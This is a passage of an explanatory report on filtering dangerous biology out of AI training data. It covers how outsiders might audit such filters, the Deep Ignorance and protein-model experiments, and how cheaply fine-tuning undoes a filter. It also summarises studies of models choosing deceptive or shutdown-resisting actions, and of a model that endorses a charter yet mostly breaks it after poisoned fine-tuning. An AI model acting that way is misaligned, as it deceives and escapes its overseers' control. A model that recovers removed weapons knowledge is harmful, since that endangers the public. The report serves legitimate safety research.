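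A weapons filter creates this problem by design, because it removes papers for their content. The removed papers will therefore differ from the remaining ones in subject and vocabulary, whatever the model was trained on. Shi and colleagues had a similar problem with web pages selected by a quality filter, so they compared pages just above the cut-off with pages just below it. An auditor could do the same with a weapons filter, but would need the filter's scores, which are not in the model.

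Training on related text also confuses the results. Banaei and colleagues found that their run improved predictions of scientific papers they had not inserted, because the model had trained on similar ones. This raised log-probability by 0.042 per token, while training on a paper itself added only 0.023 more. A model trained on plenty of harmless virology could therefore seem to have trained on the dangerous papers that its developer removed. In one demonstration, the researchers compared 13 scientific papers with forum posts, none of which the model had trained on, and the test wrongly indicated more than 99.9% of the time that the model had trained on the papers.

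Testing for a whole collection works better than testing for single documents, provided the comparison is fair. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls the collection test "a different and much easier statistical problem". Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection when they compared it with the exact twin. They needed 14 when they compared it with a run that used the same data in a different order, and 87 when they used a published checkpoint from before the insertions.

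Those figures assume that the model was trained on every document in the collection, but a leaky filter would let through only some. If one in ten got through, the average effect would be a tenth as large. The number of pairs required is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so the tester would need about 1,300 pairs instead of 13. It would be difficult to find that many documents that match a set of weapons papers but were not in the training data.

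### Why absence is harder to show than presence

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference tests can't properly support an accusation that a commercial developer trained on a particular document. The accuser would have to show how often the test flags a document that the model was not trained on. Measuring that rate requires training versions of the model without the document, which outsiders can't do. Banaei and colleagues could measure their test's false alarms only because OLMo's data and training recipe are public.

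Outsiders do, however, have sound ways to prove that a text was in the training data. A publisher can add a random nine-digit number to an article before posting it. Later, anyone who can read the model's probabilities can check where that number ranks among the billion possible ones. If the model did not train on the article, and nothing else in its data depends on the number, the chance that the true number ranks in the top k is at most k divided by a billion. A biosecurity journal could mark its papers this way to find out whether they got past a filter. Zhang and colleagues also accept hidden watermarks and a model's recitation of a long passage as proof.

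Negative results from these tests don't show that the developer filtered a text out. If the model doesn't recognise the number, the developer may never have collected the page, or the model may have been trained on it once and retained little of it. In the OLMo experiment, documents from early in the run kept at most 21% of their initial effect. A model's failure to recite a text is also weak evidence that the text wasn't in its training data. Among the texts that Hayes and colleagues' test most confidently and correctly identified as training data, even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% confidence.

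The error rates for single documents show the same imbalance. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model read a document, and uses the test that detects 3.8% of the documents a model read and falsely flags 1% of those it didn't. A positive result raises the probability to 79%, but a negative result lowers it only to 49%. One reliable positive is also enough to show that a filter missed something, whereas showing that the model read nothing dangerous requires ruling out every dangerous document, along with its translations and paraphrases.

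A developer can also dispute a finding that a document was in the training data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a model's owner could forge a training log in which the same model is produced from data that excludes the document. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) had already proved that such substitutions exist for the standard method of training, and concluded that anyone checking whether data has been removed must examine the training process as well as the model. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) argues, however, that forged batches would have to contain very unusual data, which statistical tests could expose. Outsiders would need to see the batches to run those tests.

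### Which claims this access can reach

The finished model is more useful for testing the claim that it lacks dangerous knowledge than for the other four claims a developer may be making about a filter.

| Claim | Can the finished model refute it? | Can it support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran the filter on this model's data | No, since a filter can run and still miss a text | No |
| Little weapons text remains in the data | Yes, if many dangerous texts turn out to be there | Weakly, with a large matched collection and a close reference model |
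| The model lacks the dangerous knowledge | Yes, by getting it to use that knowledge | Yes, if serious prompting and fine-tuning fail |
| The filter caused the lack | Only where the knowledge is still there | No, without an unfiltered twin |
| No better filter was available at an acceptable cost | No | No |

All this assumes open weights. The developer of a closed model may not offer fine-tuning or reveal the probabilities the model assigns to a user's text. Outsiders can still catch the model using knowledge it supposedly lacks, or reciting a document it was supposedly never trained on. But if it refuses or answers badly, they have little way to find out why.

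## What have researchers found by training filtered models from scratch?

A group that trains its own models can compare a filtered model with an otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered data, which tests of a finished model can't do. The most complete public experiment of this kind is *Deep Ignorance*, which EleutherAI ran with the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

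### The filters and the models

The researchers first trained each of the 6.9-billion-weight models on 500 billion tokens of web pages. A later stage added 50 billion tokens, half from web pages and most of the rest from scientific papers, Wikipedia, and collections of questions and answers. They made this stage heavy on science so that the unfiltered model would learn enough for a filter to have something to remove, and they stopped training once that model could pass 50% on WMDP-Bio.

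They combined the blocklist and the classifier in several ways. The "strong" filter used only the blocklist and dropped every document with at least two blocklisted terms, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the later one. The "weak" filter treated the main stage the same way, but in the later stage the classifier reviewed the flagged documents and dropped only 4.96% of the total. They replaced the dropped documents with flagged ones that the classifier had cleared, so this model still trained on plenty of biology. Another version used the classifier in both stages.

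The blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents in a labelled test set that included web pages, but more than half of the documents it flagged were false alarms. Its terms include "filoviruses", the family that Ebola belongs to, but also "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly". The researchers accepted the false alarms because they preferred removing too much to removing too little.

### What the filtered models knew

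WMDP-Bio is easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, and three other language models all got the same 405 questions right without being shown the questions. The researchers set those aside and kept the other 868. They also made a harder version, known as a cloze test, on which guessing also scores 25%. In this version, the model is never shown the four answers together. It assigns a probability to each answer separately, and the most probable one counts as its choice.

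| Test (% correct) | No filter | Blocklist only (strong) | Blocklist, with classifier in later stage (weak) | Blocklist and classifier throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 | 35.3 |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 25.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 | 43.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 78.4 |
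| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 | 51.8 |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 | 55.4 |

The filtered models did no better than guessing on the cloze version, but kept between 50% and 58% of the unfiltered model's lead over chance on multiple choice. O'Brien's later remark that the filter brought WMDP to "near-random performance" therefore fits only the cloze version. Even so, the filters removed more of the multiple-choice lead than the third that Anthropic reported, and the unfiltered model had more knowledge to begin with than Anthropic's.

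Some of the filtered models' remaining performance may have come from skill at taking tests. The researchers tried to strengthen the filter's effect by adding papers on dangerous biology, rewritten with errors by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to the later training stage, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. False statements can't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect the text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. They also checked whether the filtered models did badly merely because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. Training on almost 99,000 documents of such questions, with the biology filtered out, raised the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by about two points each, so the gap between them remained.

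The general scores show no clear damage from filtering, but two runs can differ considerably for reasons unrelated to the filter's purpose. The weakly filtered model scored seven points higher than the unfiltered one on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a story, and removing virology should not cause such a gain. The gain could come from the replacement documents or from ordinary variation between runs, and one run per filter is not enough to tell which. A real loss of a point or two in general ability would be just as hard to detect.

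### Trying to put the knowledge back

The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats. They went through the collection twice, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted throughout, withstanding over ten times as much training as the best safeguards added after pretraining.

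The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of later training that scrambles a model's internal activity whenever a text touches on the dangerous subject. Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering as long as nobody altered the weights. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which contained no virology, soon brought the knowledge back in the circuit-broken model. The same articles didn't change the scores of the filtered models, which had never learned the material. This was the test for hidden knowledge from the previous section, run on models whose history the testers knew.

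The filter offered no protection when the dangerous text was in the prompt. For this test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on biological threats. When the researchers supplied the abstract with the question, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped this, but combining the abstract with fine-tuning defeated every defence they tried.

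How much this matters depends on what an attacker lacks. The researchers point out that someone who can find the paper can read it without a model. But a model that explains a difficult paper to a beginner could help a great deal. The experiment didn't test whether the filtered models could do that, because Claude was told to write questions that a non-expert would find trivial given the abstract, so answering them takes little more than reading comprehension.

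### What one run costs, and what a study costs

A common rule puts the arithmetic in a training run at six operations for each weight and each token. Two of the six produce the model's prediction, and the other four work out how to adjust the weights. Researchers call one such operation a FLOP. For the models in *Deep Ignorance*:

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP

Suppose that an H100, the Nvidia chip the researchers used, sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 40% of its advertised maximum:

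2.3 × 10²² / (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5.7 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 16,000 hours

A run costs a little over $30,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour, and would cost about $63,000 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) assume in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. A participant in the Wei discussion priced a slightly smaller run at $20,000. The same calculation gives about 12,500 hours for that run, or $25,000 at $2 an hour, so the participant's figure is reasonable for someone who rents cheaply.

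The paper's own figure is almost the same, at 15,632 chip-hours, or about five days on 128 chips. The real runs needed 3.14 × 10²² operations, more than estimated here, mainly because the software saved memory by doing some calculations twice. But the chips also ran faster than assumed.

The study needed several runs, and the researchers saved money by reusing the longer early stage. They trained four models through that 500-billion-token stage, each on differently filtered data, and then ran eight versions of the shorter later stage from those four. The runs used 2.4 trillion tokens in total, or roughly 68,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $270,000 at $4 an hour. The contract that paid for all the pretraining came to $476,000. Trial runs, failed runs or a higher hourly price could account for the difference.

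The contract also doesn't cover all the resources the project used. EleutherAI developed the filters on donated chips, and the attacks ran on a British public supercomputer. The filtering occupied 80 H100s for a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours. That is almost a fifth of the chip-hours in a training run, but the filtering required less than 1% as much arithmetic, because much of it was plain text search, for which such chips are little use. It also took ten people to write the filter, the tests and the attacks. Half a million dollars is a large sum for a non-profit but a very small one for a company that trains frontier models.

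### How cheaply can an attacker undo a filter?

*Deep Ignorance* concedes that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. The attack it tested was modest. At six operations per weight per token, training 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which an H100 could do in nine hours. On this basis, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter would cost under $100. But *Deep Ignorance* reports that the models resisted this attack, so a successful one could cost more, and it is unclear what $1,000 would achieve.

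*Deep Ignorance* expresses hope that data will be the real obstacle. WMDP's questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a truly dangerous collection might be harder to assemble. That obstacle barely exists for models of proteins, because the sequences are in public databases.

Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom also work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained filtered protein models from scratch. Biologists write a protein's chain of amino acids as a string of letters, and these models learn to fill in hidden letters. The team used an existing design, ESM-2, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights, and removed different sets of viral proteins from the training data. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and anything closely resembling them.

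The filter worked as intended. It made the models worse at filling in viral proteins and hardly changed their performance on others. At the largest size, it also made them worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. But the losses varied greatly between viral families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77% of the loss on the fill-in task in the largest model trained without viral proteins. That model's ability to predict the effects of mutations fell by only 0.018 on a correlation scale for the influenza family, compared with 0.342 for retroviruses. Someone who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the filter protected against influenza.

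Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all the lost ability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 and cost $47 to $79. In the second-largest model, the compute needed varied by virus group. Recovery took at most 0.6 × 10¹⁸ operations for influenza A and the human-infecting viruses that are not pathogens of concern, 1.2 to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ for the other pathogens of concern, and more than 4 × 10¹⁸ for viruses of bacteria and unclassified viruses.

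This finding is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, though it appears to contradict it directly. Full recovery of the largest protein model took between 1.4 and 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. The attack that the language models resisted used 1.3 × 10¹⁹, just below that range. Perhaps the attack would also have succeeded on the language models if the researchers had continued it for another day.

A study of medical knowledge suggests that much less text can undo a filter. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical fifth of an educational web corpus and trained models with up to a billion weights on the rest. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, undid the filter's effect. The *Deep Ignorance* attack used 3,000 times as much text. The difference probably comes mainly from how success was defined. Glarou and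 Jaggi counted the filter as undone once the filtered model could predict the wording of medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. A model can get much of the way there by learning how such papers are written, without learning much medicine. Readers therefore can't conclude much from a developer's claim that a filter "withstood fine-tuning" unless they know which test the attacker had to pass.

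Glarou and Jaggi also improved on filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. The added steps did little harm to general performance, and undoing their effect took about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many as undoing the filter alone. That is still a small obstacle, but the result matters for claims that filtering has been tried and doesn't work well enough, because a developer could report honestly on its filters without ever having tested this method. The finding also took little compute, since training their largest model takes about 90 hours on one H100 by the six-operations rule.

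### When the target is a behaviour

Filtering has worked less well when developers use it for purposes other than removing facts about biology, such as keeping an image generator from producing violence or nudity. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image model several times on up to about 8 million pictures, varying the share that were unsafe. They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, nine-tenths of which tried to elicit unsafe images, and used classifiers to judge the results.

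| Unsafe pictures in the training data | Unsafe pictures produced |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% (the original collection) | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filtering helped without lowering the quality of the pictures. But even when the training data contained no picture that the filter considered unsafe, the model produced four-fifths as many unsafe pictures as it did without filtering. To check whether the filter had missed some, the researchers rebuilt the collection using four classifiers, kept only pictures that passed all four, and trained the model again. It still produced 13.6% unsafe pictures. The researchers conclude that the model can assemble an unsafe scene from harmless parts. If so, an auditor who confirms that a corpus is clean could still be wrong to infer that the model trained on it is safe.

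Later training took away part of the gain. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned every model on a small set of attractive photographs, all of which passed all four classifiers. Unsafe output from the cleanest model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. It still produced less unsafe output than the models that had started with more unsafe data, but more than the unfiltered model had before fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the photographs made the model more skilled and realistic in general, including at producing unwanted content. An outsider's comparison of models before post-training may therefore not describe the product that customers get.

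*Deep Ignorance* suggests that filters work better against precise facts than against tendencies, such as being rude or going along with a harmful request, because the facts come from a small number of documents that can be removed, while the tendencies need no particular document. The paper cites work by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, who filtered toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. The image study fits this idea fairly well. The share of unsafe training pictures had a strong effect on nudity and sexual content, where a model has to have learned what something looks like. It had no clear effect on hateful scenes or self-harm, which depend more on context.

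Geodesic Research has tested the idea on how AI systems themselves behave. The web has many stories and articles about AIs that deceive people or refuse to be switched off, and a model might learn from them how an AI is supposed to act. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion weights each. They used the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model as their baseline, which saved them a full pretraining run. For the first new model, they removed most text about AI, which was over 9% of the documents. For the second, they kept that text and added invented documents, about 1% of the data, in which AIs behave well under pressure. The third got invented documents in which AIs behave badly.

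In the test, each model faced a situation, such as designing its own successor, and chose between a good and a bad course of action. The unfiltered model chose the bad one 45% of the time, the model trained without AI text 31%, and the model trained with the good examples 9%. Bad examples raised the rate to 51%. Many of the invented documents described the same situations as the questions, so Tice and colleagues also used questions for which they had written no documents. On these, the good examples still lowered the rate, from 40% to 6%, but the bad ones had no effect.

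A model choosing at random between two options in balanced order would pick the bad one half the time. The unfiltered model's 45% is so close to this that it may reflect no settled preference rather than a bad one. The fall to 9% is much harder to dismiss, and a gap remained after ordinary post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time and the unfiltered one 34%. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two written options is very different from acting well over a long task, and that their post-training left out the reinforcement learning that the leading companies now use.

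Others have found the effect fragile under such conditions. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) further trained existing models on documents describing how an AI that assigns crews to trading ships should follow a charter of fair rules. The largest model, with about 110 billion weights, then followed the charter 90% of the time when the rules conflicted with profit. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 164 of the 8,192 final fine-tuning examples changed to favour profit, the model followed the charter 13% of the time, though it still endorsed the charter in conversation. Baines and colleagues also describe a test that OpenAI published in March 2026, in which the benefits of similar training tended to disappear once the model learned to reason at length.

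Researchers also disagree about when such text has to be added. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the good examples in the last tenth of training, or even the last hundredth. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding short reflections on values to about a tenth of the training documents worked better from the first token than when confined to a late stage. If adding the text late is good enough, outsiders can test a developer's idea by continuing the training of an open model, at a small fraction of the cost of training one from scratch. Otherwise, they need to do a full training run.

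### What carries over to a developer's filter

*Deep Ignorance* disproves the claims that filtering never keeps a model from learning a narrow body of facts and that it always ruins the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accordingly calls filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities, but warns that it is costly, makes mistakes and can harm dataset quality. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments do little to weaken Wei's argument, because he was talking about much more capable models with access to search.

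The effect of one company's filter, however, depends on details that companies don't publish. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* gives each document a score between 0 and 1. The filter removed 4.96% of the documents in the later stage when the researchers dropped everything scoring above 0.0105, and 2.02% when they raised the threshold to 0.5. A company using either threshold could truthfully say, "We filtered our pretraining data for hazardous biology."

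The fit between the filter and the test matters even more. *Deep Ignorance* took its blocklist from a collection of papers that the makers of WMDP had assembled, which includes the papers behind the test's questions, so its filter was unusually well matched to the test. That is a sensible way to find out whether filtering can work at all. But a company's filter, built from its own definition of a weapons document, might do worse on WMDP-Bio while being better at removing what a weapon-maker needs, or the other way round. The company's corpus may also contain the same facts in sources the public one lacks, such as licensed journals or text in other languages.

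Testing an exact copy of a company's filter on public data could not show that the company used the filter. Similarly, no result from Geodesic can confirm OpenAI's statement that the composition of its pretraining data improved GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. Geodesic's results do make the statement more believable, and they are a reason to ask OpenAI which text it added or removed, and at what stage.

The trained models may be these projects' most useful contribution to people who check developers' claims. EleutherAI has released 18, including filtered and unfiltered versions and models with circuit breaking, and Geodesic has released its own set. Anyone who invents a way to tell missing knowledge from hidden knowledge can try it on these models, where the right answer is public, and measure how often it is wrong before using it on a model whose developer won't disclose that answer.

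## Do small training runs settle what happens in the largest models?

The models in *Deep Ignorance* and in Geodesic's experiments have 6.9 billion weights, and few people expect a model that small to help anyone build a weapon. The argument over filtering mostly concerns models that take tens of thousands of times more computation to train. How much we can infer about those models from the outsiders' results depends on how a filter's effect changes as models grow.

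### How far the experiments are from the frontier

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, trained filtered and unfiltered models with up to 1.8 billion weights. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), AE Studio's study of removable compartments, trained models with up to 5 billion weights, including ordinary filtered ones. Both studies used about 20 tokens of text per weight, roughly the ratio that produces the best model for a fixed amount of computation.

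Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation behind AI models, puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The six-operations rule gives rough sizes for the largest filtering runs:

| Experiment | Weights in largest model | Operations | Grok 4 used more by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 4 million |
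| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 million |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | 3 × 10²¹ | 170,000 |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 22,000 |

The gap is therefore a factor of between ten thousand and ten million. It may be larger, since developers seldom publish these figures and newer runs may have used more computation than Grok 4's. Epoch AI reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, an outside group that keeps training models of the same size falls behind by another factor of ten every 17 months.

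Even outside researchers with links to a leading company have not trained models as large as the biggest ones. Anthropic supplied computing power for Roland and colleagues' larger runs. Rathi lists Anthropic as an affiliation and had support from its fellowship programme, yet he and Radford write that they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They instead used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and biology as the related subject that the filter should leave alone.

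### A filter's effect, measured in lost computation

A filtered model predicts medical text less well than an unfiltered one, so its loss on that text is higher. But a difference in loss is hard to interpret, because nobody has a feel for what 0.3 more loss means. Rathi and Radford convert it into computation. They train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot each one's loss on medical text against the computation it took. The points fall close to a curve of this form:

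unfiltered loss = k × C^(−α)

Here C is the number of operations, and k and α are constants that describe the curve. They then take a filtered model, look up its loss on the curve, and read off how many operations an unfiltered model would have needed to do equally well. The slowdown is the ratio of the two:

slowdown = operations spent on the filtered model / operations an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

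For the models with 1.8 billion weights, removing whole documents gave about a 30-fold slowdown, while replacing individual medical tokens with a placeholder gave a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. The number of operations rises with the square of the model's size in these experiments, so these slowdowns mean that the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million weights. The token-filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered one with 22 million.

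However, the smallest model in the experiment had 61 million weights, and the largest unfiltered run took only about 900 times as much computation as the smallest. The figure of 7,000 therefore seems to depend on extending the curve below the smallest model trained. Token filtering clearly did much more than document filtering, but the figure of 7,000 is less reliable than the figure of 30.

Both slowdowns grew with model size. Roland and colleagues found the same pattern in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights after removing text on cybersecurity and nuclear physics, along with code in the programming language Lisp. However, they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. They suggest that losing one subject affects small models little because these mostly learn how language works in general, which almost any text can teach, while larger models go on to learn the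 details of a subject, for which they need the text that the filter removed.

The protein model results fit this account. When Maiwald and colleagues increased model size from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the model trained without viral proteins improved 99% as much as the unfiltered model at predicting mutations in other proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones.

### A growing slowdown and a growing ability

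It would be easy to conclude that filtering will leave the largest models ignorant of whatever their developers remove. The slowdown doesn't show that, because it compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. If the filtered models follow a similar curve with a smaller exponent β, the computation an unfiltered model needs to match them grows like this:

matching computation ∝ C^(β/α)

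This keeps rising as long as β is above zero. The filtered models still get better at the subject, but they fall further behind their unfiltered counterparts.

Suppose the slowdowns from the 1.8-billion-weight models applied unchanged to a run of Grok 4's size. With document filtering's slowdown of 30, the filtered model would know as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, about 700 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* run used. With token filtering's slowdown of 7,000, it would match an unfiltered model trained with 7 × 10²² operations, only three times as many as that run. If the slowdowns kept growing, both figures would be smaller. So document filtering could slow a large model's learning by a large factor and still leave the model above a fixed safety threshold, which would fit Wei's account. It is therefore important to know whether Anthropic ever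 filtered tokens instead of documents in a large model.

Part of the trend also comes from how slowdown is measured. The curve flattens as models grow, so the same difference in loss corresponds to a larger multiple of computation. If α is 0.05, a filtered model with a loss of 3.3 and an unfiltered twin at 3.0 has a slowdown of about 7. With losses of 2.3 and 2.0, the difference is still 0.3, but the slowdown is about 16. Glarou and Jaggi report differences in loss directly, and they found no trend for document filtering. At four sizes from 113 million to 1.03 billion weights, the filter raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 1.24 to 1.39. The protein results don't have this weakness, because Maiwald and colleagues compared the models' losses and prediction scores directly. They still saw the gap widen.

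Skill at predicting medical text also differs from skill at medicine. Rathi and Radford tried giving their smaller models multiple-choice exams, but even the unfiltered ones did too badly for a filter's effect to show, so they used exams only for the models with 1.8 billion weights. At that size, the filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and the token-filtered ones answered everyday health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. These effects are large, but they come from a single model size, so the study establishes a trend across sizes only for predicting text. Roland and colleagues measured only loss. None of these experiments tested anything close to helping someone through a failed laboratory procedure.

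### What a larger model can work out for itself

One commenter on Wei's post suggested that larger models may be able to infer what a filter removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as open questions whether dangerous abilities can emerge from the harmless data left after filtering, and how this changes with scale.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from chess. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on records of games in which neither player was ever in check, an attack on the king that the player must answer at once. They then showed the models positions with a check and looked at which legal reply each model ranked highest. That reply matched the human player's move in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models that had trained on checks.

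A harder test used pairs of positions in which the same two moves swap roles, so that the legal move on one board is illegal on the other. A model that ignores the board can't get both right. Among models trained without checks, the smallest, with 9.7 million weights, preferred the legal move on both boards in 65% of pairs, and one with 163 million weights did so in 78%. Models that had trained on checks did so in 93% to 97%. Larger models therefore did infer more of what the filter had removed.

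This doesn't happen with every skill. Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters in which a digit marks where a ring of atoms closes. Marosi and Antal trained a model without teaching it to predict those digits, and it gave the correct one a probability of 0.0004 and kept adding atoms. This is probably because little else in a molecular string teaches how to close a ring, whereas ordinary chess already teaches how pieces move and attack. Weapons knowledge probably includes both kinds. A model that understands virology may work out why a technique makes a virus more dangerous, but it can't deduce a temperature that someone found by trial and error.

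In the same study, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as models improve, but closing it takes less data, because a model with more general knowledge has less left to learn. Marosi and Antal tested this on a model with 7 billion weights that had trained on only 3% of the usual amount of text about Rust, a programming language. 18% of its attempts at small Rust programs compiled, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. When they continued training the filtered model on the full corpus, it closed half of the gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the Rust text that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. After further training equal to 13% of the original run, 37% of its programs compiled, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model.

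They contrast this with the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, which used 0.055% as many tokens as pretraining. The comparison is loose because that attack trained on a concentrated collection of papers, while the Rust model was trained again on general web text. Still, it supports the suspicion that the attack stopped too early.

For medicine, Glarou and Jaggi needed about 130,000 tokens of medical papers to undo document filtering in their smallest model and about 100,000 in their largest, which had trained on nine times as much text. As a share of pretraining, the amount needed fell by more than a factor of ten. Larger protein models, by contrast, needed a greater share. Maiwald and colleagues pretrained every size of model on the same amount of data, which explains part of the disagreement, but the larger protein models also needed more data in absolute terms. For open language models, the evidence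 so far suggests that a larger model loses more to filtering and that an attacker can reverse the loss with less data relative to pretraining.

These experiments provide little evidence about models that look things up. A language model with a billion weights can't carry out a long search and act on what it finds, so neither small runs nor curves fitted to them can show how filtering affects that ability. Rathi and Radford accept that a very capable model might learn a removed subject from a few examples supplied by a search tool, or from the few documents that slip past the filter, so the benefit of filtering could shrink again at large scale. They argue that filtering would still be useful because a model that has to reason its way through an unfamiliar subject writes out more of its thinking, which gives a separate monitoring program more text to check.

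### The "bitter lesson" about quality filters

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) seems at first to count against filtering altogether. Developers usually discard most of the text they collect from the web because it is repetitive, badly written or in the wrong language. The researchers tested whether this helps when computation is plentiful and text is scarce. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. They trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text many times.

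The unfiltered sample gave the worst results when models were trained with little computation, but the best when models with at least 330 million weights were trained with enough. Adding documents with their words in random order also eventually improved the larger models. Shuffling a document would break up a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of France", but both names would still appear in the document.

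Mohri and colleagues estimate from samples of up to 10 billion tokens that training on an entire 240-trillion-token archive would beat training on data selected by a standard quality filter at about 10³⁰ operations. That is 2,000 times the computation used to train Grok 4, and the archive is 24,000 times larger than their largest sample. They cite a forecast of runs with 10²⁹ operations by 2030, so that scale may not be absurdly far away, but the result has no bearing on existing models.

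The result concerns filters meant to improve a model in general, whereas a weapons filter is meant to make it worse at one thing and can succeed even if every document it removes would have improved the model's average performance. The study does suggest that removing text always lowers a sufficiently large model's average performance. That loss is probably small for a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which removed less than a tenth of the documents, and larger for the broad filtering that Anthropic said would make its models less useful to scientists. Rathi and Radford's results are partly reassuring. They varied the share of tokens removed from 3% to 50% in models with up to 521 million weights, and found that larger models separated medicine from other subjects better under the harsher filters, though those filters also made the models somewhat worse at everything.

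The experiment with scrambled documents is a bigger worry for weapons filtering than the headline result. If a large model can learn from text with no word order, it may also learn from fragments that a filter leaves behind and a small model couldn't use.

### What a ladder of runs could support

To predict a large model's behaviour, researchers train a series of smaller models of increasing size, fit a curve called a scaling law to the results, and extend it. To test a filter, they would train two otherwise identical models at each size, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They would then measure how much ability the filter removes and how much further training it takes to restore it. They would also write down a prediction for the largest pair before training it. If such predictions held at several sizes in a row, researchers could reasonably trust the curve somewhat beyond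 the largest size tested.

Marosi and Antal have shown that small training runs can support modest extrapolation, to models about seven times larger. Using chess models with up to 431 million weights, they predicted how much withholding nine-tenths of the training on replies to check would impair a model with 3 billion. Using models with up to 1 billion weights trained on web text, they predicted the delays in six skills in a model with 7 billion. Each prediction also required the learning curve of the large model trained without any withholding. For a frontier model, only the developer has that curve.

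The gap between the published filtering experiments and frontier models is much larger. Roland and colleagues' largest model used 10,000 times as much computation as their smallest, and Grok 4 used 170,000 times as much as their largest. Ordinary fitting errors would still be tolerable. If the slowdown grows as a power of computation, an error of 0.05 in the exponent would throw off the forecast by a factor of about two. A bend in the curve would cause a far larger error, and studies of other kinds of filter have already found trends that change direction among small models.

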